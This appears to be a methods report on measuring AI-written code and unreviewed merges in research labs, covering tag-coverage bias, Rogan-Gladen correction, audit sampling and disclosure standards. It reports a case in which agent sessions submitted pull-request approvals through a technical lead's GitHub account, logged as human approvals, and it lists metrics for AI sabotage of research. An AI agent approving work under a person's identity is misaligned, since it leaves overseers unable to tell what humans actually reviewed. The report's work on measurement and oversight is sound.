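Missing tags lower the measured AI share, but they can raise or lower an autonomy figure. Suppose a laboratory merges 1,000 commits. AI produces 600 of them, and nobody reviews 450 of those before the merge. The true AI share is 60%, and the true autonomy figure is 450 ÷ 600, or 75%. The laboratory identifies AI commits by their tags, and no human commit carries a tag by mistake.

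| Share of AI commits that carry a tag | Tagged and unreviewed | Tagged and reviewed | Measured AI share | Measured autonomy figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 450 | 150 | 60% | 75% |
| 90% of unreviewed, 30% of reviewed | 405 | 45 | 45% | 90% |
| 30% of unreviewed, 90% of reviewed | 135 | 135 | 27% | 50% |

The error in the autonomy figure depends only on how the two coverage rates compare:

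measured ratio of unreviewed to reviewed = true ratio × (coverage of unreviewed ÷ coverage of reviewed)

In this example, the true ratio of unreviewed to reviewed commits is 3 to 1, or 75% unreviewed. If tags cover unreviewed commits at three times the rate of reviewed ones, the measured ratio is 9 to 1, or 90% unreviewed. If tags cover unreviewed commits at a third of the rate, the measured ratio is 1 to 1, or 50%. If the two rates are equal, the autonomy figure stays at 75% even if nine tenths of the tags are missing.

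Dividing the unreviewed AI commits by all 1,000 merged commits is safer. The true value is 45%, and the two incomplete sets of tags give 40.5% and 13.5%. If there are no false tags and the review records are correct, any error in this figure makes it too low.

### Workflows behind each pattern

Tags cover unreviewed commits better than reviewed ones when background agents commit under their own accounts and merge automatically, while researchers use agents on their own machines for work that goes to review. When a researcher reworks an agent's code and commits it under her own name, she removes the evidence of AI use from the commits that people examine most. Squash merging can also remove this evidence mainly from reviewed work, because it applies to pull requests and not to commits pushed straight to the main branch.

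The opposite pattern arises where agents with their own accounts must go through review. According to GitHub documentation quoted by Farrag and Saber, Copilot's cloud agent cannot approve or merge its own pull request, and the user who requested the work cannot approve it either. That work is therefore clearly labeled and reviewed by a human. If colleagues also run command-line agents under their own names and push directly to the main branch, those commits are unlabeled and unreviewed. Labels can miss most of this local work, as in the MIP\* = RE project, where 71.6% of the agents' commits had no mark.

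False tags have a more predictable effect. Suppose all 600 AI commits are tagged as AI, but so are 40 of the 400 human commits, and people reviewed 36 of those 40. The AI share rises from 60% to 64%, and the autonomy figure falls from 75% to 71% (454 ÷ 640). False tags move the autonomy figure towards the rate at which human commits go unreviewed, which is usually lower.

### Errors in the record of review

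The autonomy figure also depends on knowing which commits a person reviewed. If agents approved 100 of the 450 unreviewed commits through people's accounts, counting approvals would give 350 ÷ 600, or 58%, even if every tag were correct.

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes this happening at Bashi AI, a financial software startup in London. Manji, the technical lead, ran many Claude Code sessions at once, mostly through a personal GitHub account. Of the 786 pull requests the company merged over twelve weeks, 229 had an explicit agent marker. Manji checked the 342 unmarked pull requests from the lead's account against saved session transcripts and found that agent sessions had opened 330 of them. After the company began requiring approval from someone other than a pull request's author, agent sessions also submitted every approval that Manji's account gave to colleagues' pull requests.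 GitHub recorded them all as ordinary approvals by Manji.

Manji made the decision behind some of those approvals and left it to the agent for others, but kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now calculate the company's true autonomy figure. Studies that rely on account names would count all the approvals as human. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026), for example, infers who approved a pull request from who merged it, and identifies agents by patterns in bots' names.

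Missing review data causes the opposite error. In the data used in *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a comparison of five coding agents, review records cover 5.4% of Codex's pull requests and 51.2% of Copilot's. An analyst who treated every missing record as a missing review would conclude that nearly 95% of Codex's pull requests went unreviewed, but Codex users may do more of their checking in private.

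### A trend without any change in work

If AI produces 60% of commits every month but tag coverage rises from 30% to 90% as the laboratory updates its tools, the measured AI share rises from 18% to 54%. If coverage also shifts from mostly reviewed commits to mostly unreviewed ones, the autonomy figure can rise too. From the bottom row of the table to the middle one, the measured AI share rises from 27% to 45% and the autonomy figure from 50% to 90%, although nobody has changed how they work.

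A real increase in AI use can look larger than it is when the share of that use that is visible also grows. Bodkin and colleagues found visible AI use in 3.0% of pull requests to open-source AI projects in the last quarter of 2025 and 16.8% in the second quarter of 2026, averaged across repositories. To explain the entire rise, the share of AI use that is visible would have had to grow more than fivefold, for instance from 15% to 84%. That seems unlikely in six months, but a smaller increase could explain part of the rise.

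Autonomy can also appear to fall. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that 34% of repositories with agent pull requests merged all of them without review in May 2025, compared with 13% in February 2026. An increase in agent pull requests per repository would cause some of this drop even if review habits stayed the same. If each pull request has a 34% chance of going unreviewed, a repository with two will merge both unreviewed only 12% of the time. However, the share of repositories that reviewed every agent pull request rose, which such an increase would not explain, so review practice probably did change. The study identifies agents by account, so it may miss agent work that developers submitted under their own names.

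### Correcting the AI share

A laboratory that knows how often its labels are wrong can correct for the errors. The measured share consists of AI commits with a correct label and human commits with a wrong one:

measured share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Collecting the terms that contain the true share gives

measured share = true share × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

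and solving for the true share gives

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. In the codebase with a measured share of 45%, tags cover 450 of the 600 AI commits, so sensitivity is 0.75. No human commit has a tag, so specificity is 1. The formula gives 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 0.60, the true share.

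The same correction leaves the autonomy figure unchanged. Dividing both the 405 unreviewed and the 45 reviewed tagged commits by 0.75 gives 540 and 60, which is still 90% unreviewed. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains that groups with different error rates need separate corrections. Dividing the unreviewed commits by 0.9 and the reviewed ones by 0.3 gives 450 and 150, which restores the true figure of 75% unreviewed. A laboratory that publishes an autonomy figure therefore needs to measure tag coverage separately for each group.

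The correction also fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because human commits are then as likely as AI commits to get the label, and the denominator is zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that results also become unstable when the denominator is small. For the most precise detector that Horikawa and colleagues tested, which was correct for only a third of the commits it flagged, the denominator is about 0.43, so each point of error in the measured share becomes about 2.3 points in the corrected share.

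Specificity matters most when the measured share is low. With a sensitivity of 0.75, a measured share of 6% corrects to 6.8% if specificity is 0.99 but 1.4% if it is 0.95. At a measured share of 45%, the same two specificities give 59% and 57%. In a medical example from Edwards and colleagues, 5.3% of pregnant participants tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The standard error is large mostly because the validation study estimated specificity from only 32 people without HIV.

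A measured share of zero cannot be corrected. If specificity is 1, the formula returns zero whatever the sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports this problem with an AI judge that flagged no faults in a batch of conversations, and a team that turns off every tag has the same problem. The study also warns against mixing units, so a laboratory that has measured sensitivity for pull requests should not use it to correct a share of lines.

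Correcting a measured share for attribution errors can give an impossible result, which shows that an assumed error rate is wrong. For example, if a laboratory measures a share of 45% and assumes a sensitivity of 0.4, the corrected share is 112.5%. Error rates can be wrong in this way when they come from another team or an earlier version of the tools.

### Auditing the untagged commits

The most direct way to learn the error rate is to examine a random sample. In the codebase with 450 tagged commits, auditors could investigate 200 of the 550 untagged ones. If 55 of the 200 prove to be AI-produced, the estimate is

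AI-produced commits = 450 + 550 × (55 ÷ 200) = 601, or about 60%

Only the untagged part is uncertain, so the margin of error is

0.55 × 1.96 × √(0.275 × 0.725 ÷ 200) = 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points either way

This treats the 550 commits as part of a much larger stream. For these 550 alone, the margin is about 2.7 points, because the auditors have checked more than a third of them.

The same sample can correct the autonomy figure. If nobody reviewed 16 of the 55 commits, the codebase has about 405 + 550 × (16 ÷ 200) = 449 unreviewed AI commits. Dividing by 601 gives 75%, plus or minus about four points.

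The auditors should also sample the tagged commits, since an audit of untagged ones cannot find false tags. Even if 100 sampled tags all prove correct, up to 3% of the tags could still be wrong. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study that uses an AI model to search police crash reports, points out that how auditors draw the sample determines which error rates they can estimate. The 200 untagged commits show what fraction of untagged commits are AI-produced. To estimate sensitivity, the auditors need to combine that fraction with the number of tagged commits, which gives 450 ÷ 601, or 0.75.

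### Establishing the truth

The best evidence for auditing a commit's authorship is a session log whose text matches the code, or a line-level record made when the code was written. Auditors can then ask the person who merged the commit about anything the log leaves out, such as code pasted from a chatbot. They need to start before the logs expire. Manji's study covered work from July, but the surviving transcripts began in mid-September.

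Two auditors should classify each commit separately, without seeing its tag, and compare their answers. The laboratory can test the auditors by having a few engineers write some commits by hand and others with an agent, then mixing these into the sample. Auditors who misclassify many of them will not produce reliable error rates. Using an AI model to classify the sample would be cheaper, but it might make the same mistakes as the method under test.

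Some commits will have too little evidence to classify, and dropping them could bias the result, since logs of agent work on personal machines are especially likely to be lost. The laboratory can instead report a range. If auditors cannot classify another 20 of the 200 commits, the AI share is 60% if all 20 are counted as human and 66% if all 20 are counted as AI-produced.

Evidence cannot settle which attribution rule to use. Suppose the logs show that a person substantially rewrote 20 of the 55 AI-produced commits. Under a rule that excludes such commits, only 35 count, and the estimate falls from 60% to 55%, even before any review of the tagged commits. The auditors may agree on who wrote every line and still disagree about whether to count those 20. A larger sample would make both estimates more precise without bringing them closer together, so the laboratory should publish both.

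### The likely bias of each kind of evidence

The direction of the error differs by kind of evidence, and for several kinds it differs between the two figures.

| Evidence | Likely error in AI share | Likely error in autonomy figure |
|---|---|---|
| Co-author tags and agent accounts | Too low, unless editors tag human work | Either direction, depending on whether reviewed or unreviewed commits lose more tags |
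| Tool telemetry | Too low when matching fails or people use several tools | Too high if edits during review break the match |
| Detectors | Too high when AI produces few commits, too low when it produces most | Pulled towards the rate for human commits |
| Researchers' own reports | Either direction, but background work is missing | Too low, because people rarely report work they did not see |
| Task ratings | Too high when people's thinking left no written record | Too high for the same reason, and sensitive to rater disagreement about neighbouring levels |
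| Approval records | No effect | Too low if agents approve through people's accounts, too high if people review elsewhere |

These tendencies may not hold at every laboratory. For example, telemetry would make the autonomy figure too low if a laboratory ran its unreviewed agents outside the tool that collects the data.

Combining attribution sources helps only if they miss different commits. Tags and telemetry from the same coding tool would both miss code from another vendor's agent, so their agreement would be weak evidence of how much AI work the laboratory had overlooked.

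### Human review in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. The study compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents left detectable marks, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. They counted a pull request as reviewed if a person other than its author submitted a formal review within eight weeks of its creation.

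The study identified AI use from commit markers, agent accounts and branch names. It separated 42 "fleet" accounts, each of which had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. The results are for June 2026.

| Group | Merged pull requests | Reviewed, all pull requests pooled | Reviewed, repositories weighted by contributors | Human comments per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 33,535 | 78.8% | 78.2% | 1.82 |
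| Detected AI use | 9,697 | 71.2% | 78.1% | 1.44 |
| Fleet accounts | 7,781 | 19.8% | 43.9% | 0.80 |

Bodkin and colleagues conclude that human review tends to decline as evidence of automation increases. But they acknowledge that the gap in review between AI and non-AI pull requests disappears when they weight repositories by number of contributors instead of pull requests. The gap therefore seems to come from repositories that merge a lot of AI work with little review, not from a general habit of reviewing AI code less.

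Undetected AI use could also change the gap. Suppose the markers identified only half of the AI pull requests, leaving another 9,697 among those with no detected AI use. If people reviewed these at the same 71.2% rate, the true rate for human pull requests would be 81.9%, and the gap would grow from 7.6 to 10.7 points. If people reviewed 83% of the undetected ones, there would be no gap, and at 90%, AI pull requests would be reviewed more often than human ones. Developers who use agents without leaving a mark might be unusually careful or unusually careless, and it is impossible to tell which from this data.

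False positives matter much less. When the researchers checked a sample of pull requests identified only by a branch name beginning with "claude/", they found positive evidence of an agent in just 42%. Yet requiring such evidence for every less reliable branch name lowers the AI share only from 16.83% to 16.72%.

The fleet accounts are a bigger problem. Bodkin and colleagues define them by volume alone and make no claim about whether they use AI. If all the fleet pull requests were AI-produced, the review rate for AI work in June would fall to 48%, about 30 points below the human rate. If people wrote all of them, the human rate would fall to 68%, below the 71% for AI. A volume threshold may also favor accounts with weak review, since merging 300 pull requests in a quarter is much easier when they don't have to be reviewed. Even in early 2024, people reviewed only about half of the fleet's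 pull requests.

The measured review rate also depends on which repositories are counted. In June, fleet accounts had a review rate of 19.8% across all repositories but 43.6% in those that were active in every quarter of the study. Part of the apparent decline therefore comes from newer or less active projects.

Comments per line fell in all three groups, so the fall does not depend on the labels. For pull requests with no detected AI use, the rate fell from 3.96 per 1,000 lines in early 2024 to 1.82. Much of this is due to larger pull requests. The published totals imply that the average reviewed pull request in this group grew from 366 to 603 changed lines, while the average number of human comments on it fell only from 1.45 to 1.10. Reviewed pull requests with detected AI use received almost the same number, 1.11. Reviewers do seem to comment less on each line, but the line counts include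 generated and third-party files, so some of the growth may be text that nobody would have read in 2024 either.

*Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) found a much larger gap for riskier changes. Among agent pull requests that changed both a program and the systems that deploy it, 43.1% to 56.2% merged without human inspection. Even among outside contributors with no special privileges, being an agent lowered the odds of human review by 63.7%. If people reviewed 80% of comparable human pull requests, they would review about 59% of the agents'. A single autonomy figure for a whole codebase could hide this difference.

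### Metrics that depend less on authorship

Chan and colleagues (March 2026) propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. They recommend using the metrics together because each has weaknesses.

| Source of data | What the metrics track |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI performance on research tasks, alone and compared with people and mixed teams; whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage; signs of misalignment; reductions in the computing power needed for a given result |
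| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated work; attempts by AI systems to subvert research |
| Company records | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; uses of computing power; computing's share of research spending; actions AI may take without approval |

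Most of these do not require anyone to decide who produced a commit. For instance, a list of permitted actions would show whether agents may merge code or launch training runs without a person, though Chan and colleagues caution that written permissions may differ from actual practice.

The defect metric depends on attribution. Companies would record which AI-generated outputs had defects, how serious the defects were, when someone found them, and what kind of review had taken place. Chan and colleagues note that people and AI will produce many outputs together, so companies may have to track which portions came from AI.

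Reporting defects separately by level of review, as they propose, also keeps uneven tagging from distorting this metric. Suppose 12% of the 450 unreviewed AI commits and 6% of the 150 reviewed ones have defects. The true overall rate is 10.5%, but counting only tagged commits could give 11.4% if unreviewed commits are tagged more often, or 9% if reviewed commits are. Within each group, the measured rates stay at 12% and 6%, as long as defective commits are as likely to be tagged as sound ones.

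Chan and colleagues suggest that companies that want to track oversight start with AI's role in high-stakes decisions, how researchers spend their time, and permission lists. Governments could collect sensitive metrics confidentially and publish industry totals. Outside researchers could estimate headcount and computing use from public sources.

Many of the metrics are lagging indicators, so a worrying result may arrive after the best time to act. Progress may also not rise evenly with automation. AI could do nearly all research tasks while people remain the bottleneck because they still set the direction, and automating that last task might greatly accelerate progress while barely changing the metrics. Chan and colleagues add that companies may use different attribution methods, which makes comparisons misleading, and that outsiders would struggle to verify figures companies collect themselves.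 A company that feared government intervention might understate its automation.

### What a published figure needs to disclose

A reader needs at least six pieces of information to interpret an AI share or autonomy figure, because changing any one of them can change the figure even if the work stays the same.

- **Attribution rule.** The developer should explain how it treats work that people prompted, edited or selected. For an autonomy figure, it also has to define human review and say whether an approval from a person's account is enough.
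- **Unit.** A share of lines, commits, pull requests or tasks can differ greatly for the same codebase.
- **Denominator.** This includes which repositories and files the figure covers, and whether the autonomy figure is a share of AI commits or of all merged commits. In the 1,000-commit example, the choice is between 75% and 45%.
- **Coverage.** The developer should estimate what fraction of AI work its method detects, separately for reviewed and unreviewed work.
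- **Audit error.** Readers need the sample size, the margin of error, the number of false labels, and how many items the auditors could not classify.
- **Changes in method.** After changing a tag setting or matching program, the developer should calculate at least one period both ways, so that readers can separate the effect of the change from a real trend.

Of these six items, the note behind Anthropic's figure of more than 80% fully specifies only the unit.

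A complete disclosure can be short. For the codebase with a measured share of 45%, it might read:

In September, 450 of the 1,000 commits merged into the training repository carried an agent tag. A commit counts as AI-produced if an agent wrote more than half of its final lines. Based on an audit of 200 untagged commits, an estimated 60% of all 1,000 commits were AI-produced, plus or minus 3.4 points. Of the AI-produced commits, 75%, plus or minus 4 points, merged before anyone but the requester had read the changes. Tags covered about 90% of these unreviewed commits and 30% of the reviewed ones. Auditors found no false tags in a sample of 100 tagged commits and could classify every commit in both samples. The method has not changed since August.
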